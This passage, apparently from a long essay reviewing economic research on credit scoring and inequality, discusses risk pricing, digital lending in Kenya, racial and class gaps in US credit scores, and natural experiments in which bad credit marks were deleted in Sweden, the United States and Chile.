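Interest rates at the car company hardly changed, because they were already at or near the legal maximum in each state, so the company charged for risk in other ways. Melzer and Schroeder (2015), in *Loan Contracting in the Presence of Usury Limits*, found the same pattern more widely in American car loans. Where a cap prevents a dealer from charging a risky customer enough interest, the dealer finances the purchase and raises the price of the car, and the monthly payment comes out about the same. Studies that measure the price of credit only by the interest rate will therefore miss some of the inequality.

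*Regulating credit* (2025) finds that when new rules drove out lenders that knew more about their borrowers' risk of default, prices rose and people with subprime scores or no score found it harder to borrow. In the paper's model, price caps and closer oversight did the most harm to people who were likely to repay but had low conventional scores. Rules that limit what lenders charge can drive out the lenders best able to recognize such borrowers.

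Payday loans fit the theory less well than they seem to. Fourcade and Healy count the rapid growth of fringe banking, which includes payday lending, as a sign that credit has become more accessible. But a payday lender typically relies on the borrower's next pay cheque and can do without a bureau score. It also tends to charge all its customers the same fee, which is closer to a single price than to risk-based pricing. A fee of $15 on a two-week loan of $100 comes to 390 percent a year. Scoring may have helped payday lending indirectly, if people with low scores went to payday lenders because banks refused them.

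### Do high prices cause default?

A bad credit score is partly self-fulfilling if the higher payments cause defaults that would not otherwise have happened. Borrowers who pay high rates default more often, but that alone does not show that high rates cause default. Lenders charge more to people they already expect to default, and safer borrowers may turn down an expensive loan, leaving riskier borrowers to take it.

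Whether a lender can profitably serve a risky borrower depends on how much higher interest raises the chance of default. The borrower in the earlier example might have a 20 percent chance of default at an interest rate of 10 percent. If each further point of interest adds a quarter of a point to that chance, the lender has to charge about 25.3 percent to break even, and the chance of default rises to 23.8 percent. If each point adds half a point, the break-even rate is 40 percent and the chance of default is 35 percent. If each point adds six-tenths of a point, no rate lets the lender break even, because extra defaults lose it more than it gains in interest. The borrower then gets no loan again, however accurate the score is.

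Adams, Einav and Levin (2007), in *Liquidity Constraints and Imperfect Information in Subprime Lending*, provide some causal evidence from the same car company. They used sudden changes in its price schedule that gave similar customers different terms. People who borrowed more were more likely to default, and not just because riskier people wanted bigger loans. In the published version, an extra $1,000 of debt raised a given borrower's default rate by 16 percent.

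That result concerns the size of the loan, but a higher interest rate also raises the monthly payment. Borrowing an extra $1,000 over three years at 29 percent, close to the company's average rate, adds about $42 a month. Raising the rate on a $9,000 loan from 20 to 29 percent adds about $43. If people default because they can't afford the payments, the two changes should increase defaults by similar amounts. The comparison is rough, because a bigger loan also gives people more to gain by not repaying. The company's customers were also unusually short of cash, so other borrowers may cope better with an extra $42 a month.

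A cleaner test would offer everyone the same interest rate, then lower it for a random half of those who accepted. Both halves would contain the same kinds of people, so any difference in default would come from the interest rate.

A lower credit score can make borrowing more expensive even for someone who has done nothing wrong. When card issuers cut credit limits during the financial crisis, some customers' scores fell by more than 50 points in 2009, according to an article in Limn. The lower scores triggered contract clauses that raised interest rates, in some cases from 7.99 percent to 28 percent, even for people who had never missed a payment. That increase adds about $1,000 a year on a balance of $5,000. Some of these people probably defaulted because of the higher rates, but unemployment was also rising, so the effect of the rates can't be measured from that year's card defaults.

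### Scoring people by their phones in Kenya

American lenders had decades of repayment records, whereas many Kenyans had mobile phones but had never had a bank loan. In 2007 the phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a mobile money transfer service, and Safaricom soon held records on much of the population. In 2012 it joined with the Commercial Bank of Africa to offer M-Shwari, a savings and loan product. The M-Shwari scorecard used call records and airtime purchases, and customers could borrow between about $1 and $500 without collateral.

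*Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes how lenders and startups build such scores. Mwesigwa spent nine months in Nairobi in 2025, observing four startups and interviewing 30 people in and around the industry. Most lenders have no direct access to Safaricom's records, so their apps read customers' text messages instead, with the customers' permission. M-Pesa sends a text after every transaction, and from these texts a lender can work out fairly well what someone earns and spends, including on betting. One team labelled 50,000 messages by hand so that software could learn to sort them.

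A new lender also has no past loans to show who repays. A data scientist who had worked on early scorecards at a large bank said they began with "expert guesswork". The lenders then made small loans to see who repaid. One startup, which the study calls Moonshot, based its first model mainly on how much money passed through a person's account. Only about 20 percent of borrowers repaid. People with plenty of money coming in turned out to borrow from five or six lenders at once and not to worry much about small penalties.

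American modellers have to guess how rejected applicants would have behaved. Lenders in Kenya found out by making loans and absorbing the losses on bad ones, which was cheap because a first loan could be as small as 500 shillings, or about $4.

Moonshot later replaced yes-or-no decisions with individual credit limits. A borrower it was unsure about might start with a smaller loan than someone with similar finances, and could borrow more after repaying. The startup's data lead said the smaller loan was not a penalty, although it may well feel like one to the borrower.

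The scores are not very precise for new customers. A data scientist at a large bank considered a Gini coefficient of 0.3 decent for a model that scores first-time applicants. That means the model ranks a defaulter below a non-defaulter 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. For existing customers, a good model reaches 0.6, or 80 percent.

This imprecision makes loans expensive. A product manager at another bank said that 20 to 30 percent of new mass-market borrowers default. If 25 percent default and again return 40 percent of the principal, a lender must charge a fee of 20 percent per loan to get its money back. On a 30-day loan, that is about 240 percent a year. Critics have accused Kenyan digital lenders of charging more than 100 percent a year, but some of that covers losses on new borrowers. Lenders hope to profit from people who repay the first loan and borrow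 again, since these borrowers usually repay the next loan too.

Some of the signals the models use reflect poverty more than willingness to repay. Moonshot treats loan applications from several people on one phone as suspicious. This may well be a sign of fraud, but sharing a phone is also common in rural areas and among poor people in cities, the groups that digital lenders say they want to reach. Phone companies also resell unused numbers, so a new owner can inherit the previous owner's bad debts.

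Access to credit has widened. In a World Bank survey published in 2025, 32 percent of Kenyan adults borrowed from mobile-money providers, and 25 percent borrowed only from them. These figures don't show whether the loans leave people better off. Researchers could test this by following applicants who scored just above and just below a lender's cut-off, who should be alike in most ways except whether they got a loan.

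The Kenyan government tried to go further with the Hustler Fund, launched in November 2022 for people whom existing lenders turned away or offered tiny amounts. A telecoms engineer who knew the project said that its designers did not use signals other lenders relied on, such as betting and account turnover. A Kenyan civil rights group later reported a default rate of 68.3 percent. This cannot be blamed on the scoring alone, because the president had announced that the fund would not report defaulters to the credit bureaus, and many borrowers may have seen the money as a political gift.

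Other lenders did report people who failed to repay. By 2020, Kenya's credit bureaus had negative listings for more than 2.6 million people, about 15 percent of whom owed less than $2. A senior official said a listing lasts seven years. Before phone loans, many of these people would have had no credit record. A bank might still have refused them, but not because of a recorded default.

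## Who receives which credit score in the United States

In Kenya, some borrowers were given negative listings over debts of less than $2. American credit bureaus also record small debts, and they hold files on nearly all adults, so the United States is a good place to study who gets which score and why.

### A census of credit scores

Credit bureaus don't record a person's race or their parents' income, so researchers have often had to guess them. Bakker and colleagues linked the files of a major credit bureau to census answers and federal tax returns for more than 25 million people. Their main sample covers everyone born between 1978 and 1985 who has a Social Security number. They identified the parents from old tax returns that listed members of this sample as dependants. A second sample contains 1 percent of people of all ages. The bureau supplied a snapshot every four years from June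 2004 to June 2020, each including a VantageScore 4.0. This score, a rival to FICO, runs from 300 to 850 and predicts who will fall at least 90 days behind on an account within two years.

Because the study started from lists of people rather than credit files, it could count those without a file. By age 30, 91 percent of people had a credit file. The figure was 94 percent for Black Americans and 93 percent for people whose parents were in the poorest fifth by income. Black 30-year-olds had 10 accounts on average, and White 30-year-olds had 11. Fourcade and Healy put people without a score at the bottom of their hierarchy, but in these data that group is small, and Black people and people from poor families are no more likely to be in it. Most of the sorting therefore happens among people who have a file. The data leave out people without Social Security numbers and people whom the census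 missed.

The scores themselves differ a great deal:

| Group, all ages, 2020 | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 779 |
| White | 719 | 743 |
| Hispanic | 670 | 671 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 641 | 625 |
| Black | 621 | 604 |

Lenders typically call a VantageScore of 600 or less subprime and a score above 660 prime. The median Black American's score is just above the subprime range, while the median White American's is well inside the prime range. Scores also rise with parents' income. People aged 35 to 42 averaged 630 if their parents were in the poorest fifth and 740 if their parents were in the richest fifth.

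Parents' income does not account for the racial gap. Black people scored 75 points lower on average than White people whose parents had the same income rank. Hometown matters almost as much as race. White people with parents at the 25th percentile of income averaged 719 if they grew up in Brooklyn and 629 if they grew up in Indianapolis. Men and women had nearly identical scores despite different incomes.

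### The same gap at 25 and at 60

The credit score gap between Black and White Americans was 95 points at age 25, 97 at 35 and 92 at 60. These figures compare people of different ages at one point in time, rather than following the same people as they age. But the gap at age 40 was about the same in 2004 (91 points) as in 2020 (94).

Bakker and colleagues sorted people in their twenties into fifths by their 2008 credit scores and looked at the same people again in 2020. The average scores of the second and fourth fifths were 134 points apart in 2008 and 122 points apart in 2020. Individual scores may have fluctuated in between, but if people had moved freely between bands, the two averages would have converged. This persistence makes it more reasonable to compare score bands with occupational classes.

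### Unpaid phone and electricity bills

Bakker and colleagues examined which items on a credit report produced the gap by reweighting the Black sample to match the White sample on one set of characteristics after another. The gap was 88 points in 2008. Matching people on whether someone had added them to a credit card as an authorised user, as parents often do for their children, removed 12 percent of it. Matching on the age and type of their first account removed another 1 percent, and matching on late payments and other signs of non-payment removed a further 65 percent. Since late payments are used to calculate the score, this shows which input differs most between the groups, but not why.

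Most people in their early twenties have no mortgage and little other debt. Their most common serious delinquency is a household bill that a company has passed to a debt collector. According to the study's *Online Appendix*, 35 percent of Black 30-year-olds and 11 percent of White 30-year-olds had an unpaid utility bill (including phone, television, electricity and gas) with a debt collector. The average amounts were fairly similar, at $984 and $787. Medical debts were the next most common kind, though VantageScore 4.0 no longer counts them.

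Phone companies charge people with bad credit scores much the same prices as everyone else, so high interest rates cannot explain why people fail to pay their phone bills. But a small unpaid phone bill can later make it harder to get a car loan.

### What a score of 650 predicts

Credit scores understate the differences in repayment between racial and ethnic groups. Bakker and colleagues compared people who had the same score in 2016 by checking who fell at least 90 days behind on any account by 2020. At a score of 650, 61 percent of Black borrowers did, compared with 52 percent of Hispanic, 47 percent of White and 39 percent of Asian borrowers. Correcting this miscalibration would widen the gap in average scores between Black and White Americans from about 100 points to about 130.

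People with the same credit score also fall behind on payments at different rates depending on class and place. Among people with a score of 650, 54 percent of those with parents in the poorest fifth fell behind, compared with 43 percent of those with parents in the richest fifth. The errors were largest for people in their early to mid twenties, when missed payments had begun to differ between groups but scores did not yet reflect the difference.

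These percentages are not default rates on new loans. A borrower may fall behind on a phone bill and still pay the mortgage, and lenders often use information besides the score.

Bakker and colleagues built their own prediction from the same credit files and found much the same errors, so the formula itself is not the cause. Vicki Bogan, who discussed the paper at a conference in November 2025, suggested that differences in how much people's incomes fluctuate might be responsible.

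If lenders look only at the score, Black borrowers with a score of 650 get better terms as a group than their later delinquencies would justify. But the 39 percent who did not fall behind paid the same price as the 61 percent who did. The result also does not show that lenders treat Black applicants fairly. A loan officer can still treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their race, and many studies find racial gaps in lending, especially where officers have discretion.

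### The opposite result for people who pay

Bakker and colleagues also compared the starting scores of people who did not fall seriously behind between 2016 and 2020. Among them, Black people had started with scores 75 points lower than White people, and Hispanic people 36 points lower. Computer scientists call this a failure of balance, meaning that people with the same outcome got different scores depending on their group.

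Both results can be true at once, as an invented example shows. Suppose a score has only two values. In every group, 10 percent of people with the high score fall behind, and so do 50 percent of people with the low score, which makes the score perfectly calibrated. Two groups have 100 members each:

| | Group E | Group F |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 80 | 40 |
| Low score | 20 | 60 |
| People who pay | 82 | 66 |
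| Payers with the high score | 72 (88%) | 36 (55%) |

Among people who pay every bill, those in group F are much less likely to have the high score than those in group E. Adjusting the scores until payers in both groups were equally likely to have it would destroy the calibration, so the same score would no longer mean the same risk of falling behind in each group. When groups fall behind at different rates, a score can be calibrated and also give payers in both groups the same chance of a high score only if it predicts perfectly.

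Some of the 75 points may reflect earlier missed payments. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) reports a stricter comparison from an earlier version of the study, limited to people with spotless records before and after the score. At age 25, Black people in this group still scored more than 30 points lower than White people, and the gap shrank by more than half by middle age. The appendix reports a gap of 16 points among people in the main sample who were never even 30 days late from 1997 to 2020. That figure deserves some caution because the averages behind it are strangely low, at 551 for White people and 535 for Black people.

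Lenders care mostly about calibration because they want to know how often borrowers with a score of 650 will default, while people who have always paid care more about balance. Neither property determines whether it is fair to judge a mortgage application by a phone bill the applicant missed at 22.

### The dispute over ZIP codes

By contrast, in a 2022 report on its own credit score, VantageScore Solutions had found that people with the same score had nearly identical delinquency rates whatever their race. The company used data from 2014 to 2016 that did not include anyone's race, so it relied on the racial make-up of each person's ZIP code instead.

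Bakker and colleagues repeated the exercise and got the company's result when they used ZIP codes, but not when they used each person's own race. A proxy such as ZIP code can hide a racial gap. Suppose two ZIP codes have equal numbers of people with a score of 650. Of these people, 60 percent are Black in the first ZIP code and 10 percent in the second, and the rest are White. If 61 percent of Black people and 47 percent of White people fall behind, the totals are 55.4 percent in the first ZIP code and 48.4 percent in the second. An analyst who had only these totals, and counted each person in the first ZIP code as six-tenths Black and each person in the second as one-tenth Black, would estimate rates of about 54 percent for Black people and 51 percent for White people, a gap of about 4 points instead of 14.

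ZIP codes are a better proxy for race in simpler questions, such as estimating a group's median score. In places where more than 60 percent of residents were Black, the median score was 602, almost the same as the true median of 604 for Black Americans. The proxy fails in this test because the test depends on differences between people with the same score, many of whom live near each other. Individual records provide much better evidence, which agrees with what the Federal Reserve Board found in data from 2003 and 2004.

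### How much does income explain?

The obvious explanation for missed payments is a lack of money. Bakker and colleagues ranked people from 0 to 100 by their average household income from 2004 to 2008, when they were mostly in their twenties. Among people of the same race, parental income and hometown, each additional rank went with a 0.35-point lower chance of a serious delinquency in those years. Black people ranked about 16 places lower than White people on average, and their delinquency rate was 37 points higher. Income therefore accounts for

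0.35 × 16 = 5.6 points, and 5.6 ÷ 37 ≈ 15 percent of the gap.

At that slope, income could explain the whole gap only if the two groups were about 106 ranks apart, which is more than the scale's full range.

Without the adjustments for race, parental income and hometown, the slope rises to 0.53, which would bring the share to about 23 percent. When Bakker and colleagues allowed for every possible sequence of income over the five years, the original 15 percent rose to 19 percent. Adding survey data on savings and other wealth, available for only 7,200 people, raised it to 33 percent.

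The researchers conclude that income and wealth explain at most 10 to 35 percent of the gaps between groups. They call this an upper limit because people with higher incomes probably have other advantages that help them pay, which would make income look more important than it is. But some of their estimates are higher. Incomes from 2004 through 2020 explained 36 percent of the racial gap in later delinquencies and 45 percent of the gap between people from richer and poorer families.

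A person's income in 2020 predicted their delinquencies in 2004–2008 better than their income at the time did, even though the later income couldn't have paid those earlier bills. Bakker and colleagues suggest that later income reflects other traits that also help people pay. Alternatively, income in a person's twenties may be a poor guide to the resources they can draw on, in which case the 15 percent figure is too low.

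Even so, low income seems unlikely to explain most of the gap. Among people whose household income exceeded $100,000 in every year from 2004 to 2008, the gap between Black and White people was still 22 points. Above $300,000 it was 37 points, though only 4,100 people of all races were in that group. Bakker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which giving people $1,000 a month for three years had no significant effect on delinquencies.

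### Children who moved

If income explains so little, the differences may begin earlier. People who grew up in places where most residents pay their debts tend to pay theirs too, but the place may not be the cause, because their families may have been different to start with.

Bakker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of growing up in a county from the effect of the family. They studied about 5 million people whose parents moved between counties exactly once, and compared those who moved at different ages. Families who choose a county with few delinquencies may well be more careful with money. But if they are equally careful whatever age their children are when they move, the comparison removes that difference, and any extra benefit from arriving young must come from spending more of childhood there.

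Each additional year in a county with a delinquency rate one point lower reduced a child's own later rate by about 0.02 points. In their model, the effect of a move is

0.52 × (1 − age at move ÷ 25) × the difference between the counties.

A child who moves at age 5 to a county where the delinquency rate is 20 percentage points lower is about 8.3 points less likely to fall behind on payments as a young adult. For a child who moves at 15, the reduction is about 4.2 points. The figure of 0.52 means that growing up in a place accounts for about half of the difference between hometowns.

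Two checks support this. When parents moved before a child was born, moving even earlier brought no extra benefit, as one would expect if childhood years are what matter. Among siblings who moved together, the younger ones benefited more, with an estimate of 0.50. But sibling comparisons can't rule out every other cause, because if a family moved when a parent found a better job, the younger child would also have had more years with the higher income.

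Moving after about age 25 had no effect, which counts against the idea that local lenders cause the differences. Higher adult income accounted for at most about a tenth of the childhood effect. Knowledge of interest, inflation and investment risk explained very little of the racial gap. Children picked up particular local problems. For example, those who spent more of their childhood in places where people fell behind on car loans were more likely to do the same. Bakker and colleagues tentatively attribute this to habits and strategies that children learn from people around them.

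The 52 percent figure applies to differences between hometowns, not to the gap between Black and White Americans, though that gap also varies by place. White people who grew up in Norfolk County, Massachusetts, and in DuPage County, Illinois, had similar delinquency rates, but the rate for Black people was 32 points lower in Norfolk. When families moved, Black and White children's outcomes shifted mainly toward those of local people of their own race. Childhood surroundings therefore seem to affect the part of the racial gap that varies by place, but the study design cannot show what causes the rest.

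### Thin files and noisy scores

Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores were less precise for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Differences in the contents of credit files explained about half of the gap. For applicants with one or two accounts, the score ranked a defaulter below a non-defaulter about 72 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for those with 10 to 14 accounts. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, notes that people with short records and one or two blemishes were especially hard to assess. Most of the rest of the gap was among people with no past defaults, where a first default was harder to predict for minority and low-income applicants. Adding data on payday loans did not help.

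To estimate the effects of noise in credit scores, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky the applicants near a lender's cut-off were. American regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer neighbourhoods, and banks approve more applications shortly before an examination. Defaults on these extra loans show how often applicants who barely qualify fail to repay. From this and other data, they estimated that minority applicants' scores contained 2.2 times as much noise as other applicants' scores.

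They then simulated a market in which the scores were equally precise. Minority applicants' approval rate rose by 8 percentage points from about 35 percent, which closed about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from lenders no longer rejecting good risks. For low-income applicants, the approval rate rose by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also led lenders to reject bad risks they had been approving by mistake. The low-income estimate is less reliable because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to that group. Both simulations assume that nothing else about applicants or lenders would change.

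### Where the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from studying different people. Bakker and colleagues studied the whole population and found that Black and White 30-year-olds had almost the same number of accounts. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, grouped all minorities together, and found many more thin files among minority applicants. A group that averages 10 accounts can also include many people with only one or two.

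The studies also seem to disagree about calibration. Bakker and colleagues write that Blattner and Nelson found no sign of miscalibration among mortgage applicants, and suggest that lenders may correct the score's errors with other information. But the 2021 version of Blattner and Nelson's paper reports miscalibrated scores. The groups looked more alike among applicants who barely qualified, where 6.9 percent of the minority group and 6.3 percent of the other group defaulted. Those default rates are evidence about lenders' decisions, which use more than the score.

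Blattner and Nelson add that noise alone can make a score look biased. Suppose the average score is 600 in one group and 700 in another, and half of the variation within each group is noise. If someone from the first group scores 650, noise has probably raised their score, and the best guess of their true level is 625. If someone from the second group scores 650, noise has probably lowered their score, and the best guess is 675. The two people then have different risks despite having the same score, even though the formula favours neither group.

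The more serious disagreement is about remedies. Bakker and colleagues doubt that changing the scoring system can close the gaps, because scores already understate the differences in repayment. They favour help during childhood and early adulthood. Blattner and Nelson think better data could help many minority applicants now. Both could be right, because more precise scores would let more of the reliable borrowers in a low-scoring group meet a lender's cut-off, even if the group's average stayed the same. Neither study tested a real reform of this kind.

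### Recorded in childhood or made by the score?

One reading of this evidence is that credit scores reflect differences that begin in childhood. People start missing payments early, mostly on bills whose price doesn't depend on a score, and low scores follow. Where people grew up affects whether they pay, and scores understate the resulting gaps in repayment. On this reading, abolishing credit scores would leave most of the inequality in place, and lenders might find cruder ways to guess who will pay.

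The other interpretation is that the score turns small early debts into a lasting disadvantage. Someone who fails to pay a $984 phone bill at 22 may pay more for a car at 25, fall behind on the loan and still have a low score at 35. Blattner and Nelson describe a related trap, in which people who cannot get credit do not build the records they would need to get it later. They call this "credit score hysteresis", after economists' term for unemployment that outlasts its original cause.

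The first reading better explains how the gaps begin, but why they last is much less clear. A late payment stays on an American credit report for seven years, so the unpaid bills behind the low scores of 2008 had disappeared by 2020. Something else must have kept those scores down, perhaps expensive credit or the same difficulties that caused the first missed payment. The calibration test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a delinquency that a low score helped to cause still counts as a correct prediction. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their appendix and leave the effect of the score on repayment to future research.

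The two readings also overlap. Parents' credit scores explained 37 percent of the gap in delinquencies between Black and White young adults, more than the young adults' own incomes in those years did. That may reflect habits learned at home. But parents with low scores may also have paid more for loans and had less to spend on their children. If so, the parents' scores helped create the childhood differences that show up in today's scores.

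## What happens when a bad mark is deleted: Sweden, the United States and Chile

Deleting a bad mark is the most direct way to test whether a score itself affects people. When an old default disappears from a credit report, the person has the same job, savings and habits as the day before, and only the classification has changed. If they then borrow more or find work more easily, the record had been limiting their access to credit or jobs.

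Credit bureaus routinely delete bad marks because most countries limit how long bureaus may report them. But people also recover from a crisis as the years pass, so to separate the effect of deletion from that recovery, a researcher needs a comparison group whose marks stayed on file longer. This comparison measures the effect of keeping a mark for extra months or years, but it can't show how someone's life would have gone if they had never had the mark.

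### A computer upgrade in Sweden

Swedish law lets credit registries keep a record of a missed payment for no more than three years. Until October 2003 the registries deleted old marks only once a year, on 31 December, so someone who defaulted in February kept the mark for almost four years. When the registries upgraded their computers, the government reinterpreted the law, and the registries began to delete each mark exactly three years after recording it.

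*The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016) used this change as a natural experiment. Someone who defaulted on 1 February 2000 kept the mark for three years and eight months, until the new rule took effect, while someone who defaulted on 1 February 2001 kept it for exactly three years. Neither could have known about the change when they defaulted. People who defaulted in October or November of either year kept the mark for three years. The researchers therefore compared early-year with late-year defaulters in the 2000 and 2001 groups, before and after the marks disappeared, so that a recession or boom that affected everyone would cancel out.

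The sample was 15,232 customers of Swedish pawnbrokers who had defaulted in 2000 or 2001 and then gone 20 months without another default. They were poor, with an average pre-tax income of about $12,200, and only 43 percent worked for the whole year.

Because of the change, the early defaulters of 2001 lost their marks 5.5 months sooner on average. The share who worked for the whole year rose by 2.8 percentage points, and wages rose by about $480 a year. The published version, *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (2018), states in its abstract that one additional year of negative information cuts employment by 3 percentage points and earnings by $1,000. In the working paper, though, only the earnings figure is scaled up to a full year, from about $480. The employment figure reflects the 5.5-month difference, so a full year may reduce employment by more than 3 points.

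Two checks make the result more believable. People whose marks disappeared seven months earlier gained more than those whose marks disappeared three or five months earlier. When the researchers compared the 2001 and 2002 defaulters, who were all subject to the new rule, they found no effect.

Bos and colleagues think these gains more likely came from employers checking the records than from better access to credit, which could have helped by, for example, letting people repair the car they needed for work. Banks could see a person's whole file, including the number of missed payments, but employers saw only a flag that looked the same for one missed payment as for ten. After deletion, borrowing rose only among people with many missed payments on file, presumably because banks had never worried much about the others. Employment rose by about the same amount in both groups, which fits with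 employers reacting to the flag. Credit also seems a less likely cause because the extra borrowing was only a quarter as large as the extra wages, and spouses' incomes did not rise.

The number of missed payments was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that a crude classification did the most unjustified harm to people with minor lapses, whom banks considered fairly safe but employers could not distinguish from others with a bad mark. The effect was also concentrated among people with 11 or fewer years of schooling, who have fewer other qualifications to show an employer.

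### Old bankruptcies in the United States

American credit bureaus delete a Chapter 7 bankruptcy from credit reports after ten years, the legal limit, but have chosen to delete a completed Chapter 13 bankruptcy after seven. In Chapter 7, people give up any assets the law does not protect and the court cancels most of their debts. In Chapter 13, they keep most of their assets and repay part of the debt over three to five years.

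Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, compared the two groups around the seventh year, when only the Chapter 13 group had its flags deleted. The groups differ, since people often choose Chapter 13 to save a house. But the comparison requires only that their outcomes would have followed similar paths without the deletion, and most outcomes had done so before it. The researchers used credit files for about 300,000 people and tax records for 3.5 million.

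The average credit score rose by about 9 points, from 594, as soon as the bankruptcy flag was deleted. Three years later, credit card limits were $1,328 higher and card debt was $781 higher than they would have been without the deletion. The average limit before deletion was $2,784. The share of people with a mortgage rose by 2 percentage points in the first year, but only among those whose flags were deleted from 2008 onward, when lenders had become stricter. So the flag itself had still been restricting credit seven years after the bankruptcy.

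The average score gain shrank from 9.4 points in the first year to 5.5 in the second and 2.2 in the third. If better scores led to cheaper credit, fewer missed payments and still better scores, the gain should have grown. The higher card balances, which lower a score, may explain part of the decline. But the result is evidence against a strong feedback loop, at least for people this long after a bankruptcy.

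Employment and earnings hardly changed. Three years after deletion, the share of people with any wages was 0.2 percentage points lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out an increase of more than 0.4 points.

To find out why, Dobbie and colleagues looked at people whose flags had recently disappeared. New lenders and employers could no longer see the bankruptcy, but the researchers could. Among people with similar earlier credit scores, those with a hidden bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years, compared with a rate of 19.3 percent for people who had never filed. For mortgages the difference was 11.1 points, on a rate of 11.7 percent. But among people who started jobs in the same industry at similar wages, a hidden bankruptcy made a difference of at most 0.9 points to the chance of still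 being in the job three years later. An employer who ignored the flag would have lost very little. (Staying in a job is only a rough measure of doing it well.)

### Why the job effects differ

In both countries deletion gave people more credit, but only in Sweden did it help them find work.

| | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | Missed payments | Bankruptcy |
| Age of the mark when deleted | 3 years or slightly more | 7 years |
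| Had any wages before deletion | 79% | 87.5% |
| Effect on having any wages | +3 points | No detectable effect |

The people in the Swedish sample were poorer and had weaker ties to the labour market, and a bad mark may matter most to such people. This can explain only part of the contrast, because Dobbie and colleagues found small effects in nearly every group they examined, including minorities and people who lost their flags just after the financial crisis, when jobs were scarce. They found hints of a modest gain among people without jobs, but only with some statistical methods.

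Employers in the two countries also saw different reports. The Swedish flag stood at the top of the report and disappeared once the last missed payment expired, leaving a clean file. American employers usually get a report that lists individual debts but omits the score. The average score in the American sample was still only about 600 after deletion, so many of these files probably contained other bad marks. A seven-year-old bankruptcy may also worry an employer less than a three-year-old default.

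Dobbie and colleagues prefer another explanation, that a bad mark is a much worse sign in Sweden because so few people have one. In a 2008 survey, 0.6 percent of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage and 0.7 percent on another loan, whereas 20.8 percent of American households were late on a debt payment in 2007. This explanation is plausible and fits the theory of classification situations, because the same behaviour then harms a person's prospects more where the category is rarer. But nobody has run the hidden-flag test in Sweden, so we don't know whether Swedish employers were right to treat the mark as a warning. The two studies also differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most.

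The evidence supports the claim that a record itself affects credit. Whether it also affects jobs seems to depend on the mark and the country.

### Chile hides 2.8 million people's defaults

The Swedish study can't show whether people with newly clean records took jobs that would have gone to someone else. The same question arises with loans, and a deletion big enough to change the whole lending market can answer it. Chile carried out such a deletion in February 2012.

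A Chilean law made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of anyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) at the end of 2011. According to press reports, it was meant to help people who had fallen into debt after the 2010 earthquake. It covered about 2.8 million people, or 21 percent of adults, including 84 percent of bank borrowers in default. Lenders could no longer use bureau records to distinguish them from people who had never defaulted. Banks could still see defaults at other banks through the regulator, but not unpaid debts to department stores or utilities.

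An invented example shows what happens when a lender has to treat the two groups alike. The lender, as before, pays 5 percent for its funds and recovers 40 percent of the principal when a borrower defaults. In the example, 80 people have a clean record and a 5 percent chance of default, while 20 have a past default and a 20 percent chance. If each group is charged its own break-even rate, 8.4 percent for the first and 21.3 percent for the second, all 80 in the first group take a loan, but only 10 in the second do.

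Then the law hides past defaults, and the lender has to charge everyone the same rate. At about 11 percent, all 20 people in the second group want a loan, but suppose 16 of the 80 in the first group decide a loan is no longer worth it. The lender now has 84 borrowers and can expect 7.2 of them to default, a rate of 8.6 percent. The break-even interest rate is 11.1 percent.

| | Loans before | Rate before | Loans after | Rate after |
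|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 80 | 8.4% | 64 | 11.1% |
| Past default | 10 | 21.3% | 20 | 11.1% |
| Total | 90 | | 84 | |

The smaller group gains a lot, each member of the larger group loses a little, and total lending falls. Total lending would not have fallen if just 5 people with clean records had dropped out, because the lender would then have made 95 loans. The total depends on how many safe borrowers leave when the price rises, which only real data can show.

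For *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2019), Liberman, Neilson and colleagues had records on every bank borrower in Chile. They trained a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each person's risk of default with and without the hidden records. This let them estimate how much riskier or safer each person looked to a bank after the law. They then compared people whose predicted risk changed by at least 15 percent with those whose risk changed less. The groups' borrowing had moved in parallel before the law.

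After the deletion, about 608,000 people looked safer to lenders and borrowed 11.8 percent more, or around 17,000 pesos ($34) each over six months. Another 2.1 million or so looked riskier and borrowed 6.4 percent less, or around 14,000 pesos ($28) each. Across the two groups, borrowing fell by 3.5 percent, about $40 million. A simpler comparison of people with and without defaults would have missed the losses. Borrowing by people with defaults rose by 46 percent relative to people without them, partly because those without defaults borrowed less.

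The law moved credit from people who had paid their bills to otherwise similar people who hadn't. The losers tended to be poorer people who borrowed small amounts, and almost none of them had defaulted on a bank loan. Richer borrowers were mostly unaffected because banks had plenty of other information about them. The median interest rate on small loans rose by 5.3 percentage points, from 26 percent, while rates on large loans did not change.

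These estimates depend on the assumption that the law didn't affect people whose predicted risk barely changed. Liberman and colleagues tested this by comparing people whose defaults totaled just under the law's limit of 2.5 million pesos with people just over it. The two groups borrowed the same amount where hiding the defaults barely changed predicted risk, but people just under the limit borrowed more where it lowered predicted risk.

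Whether Chileans were worse off overall is harder to judge. Liberman and colleagues estimated the surplus from lending, which is the value of loans to borrowers minus the cost of providing them. Some of this surplus was already lost because lenders were uncertain who would repay, and in the main version of their model the law increased that loss by 66 percent. But that version assumes that lenders only cover their costs. If lenders overcharge all borrowers, especially risky ones, the increase can disappear. The results also depend on how the average borrower's risk changes as lending grows or shrinks, which the researchers could not determine from the data. And the model leaves out benefits outside the credit market, such as the jobs that Swedes gained.

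The bureaus kept recording new defaults, and within three years almost as many people had a reported default as before the law.

### A smaller purge in the United States

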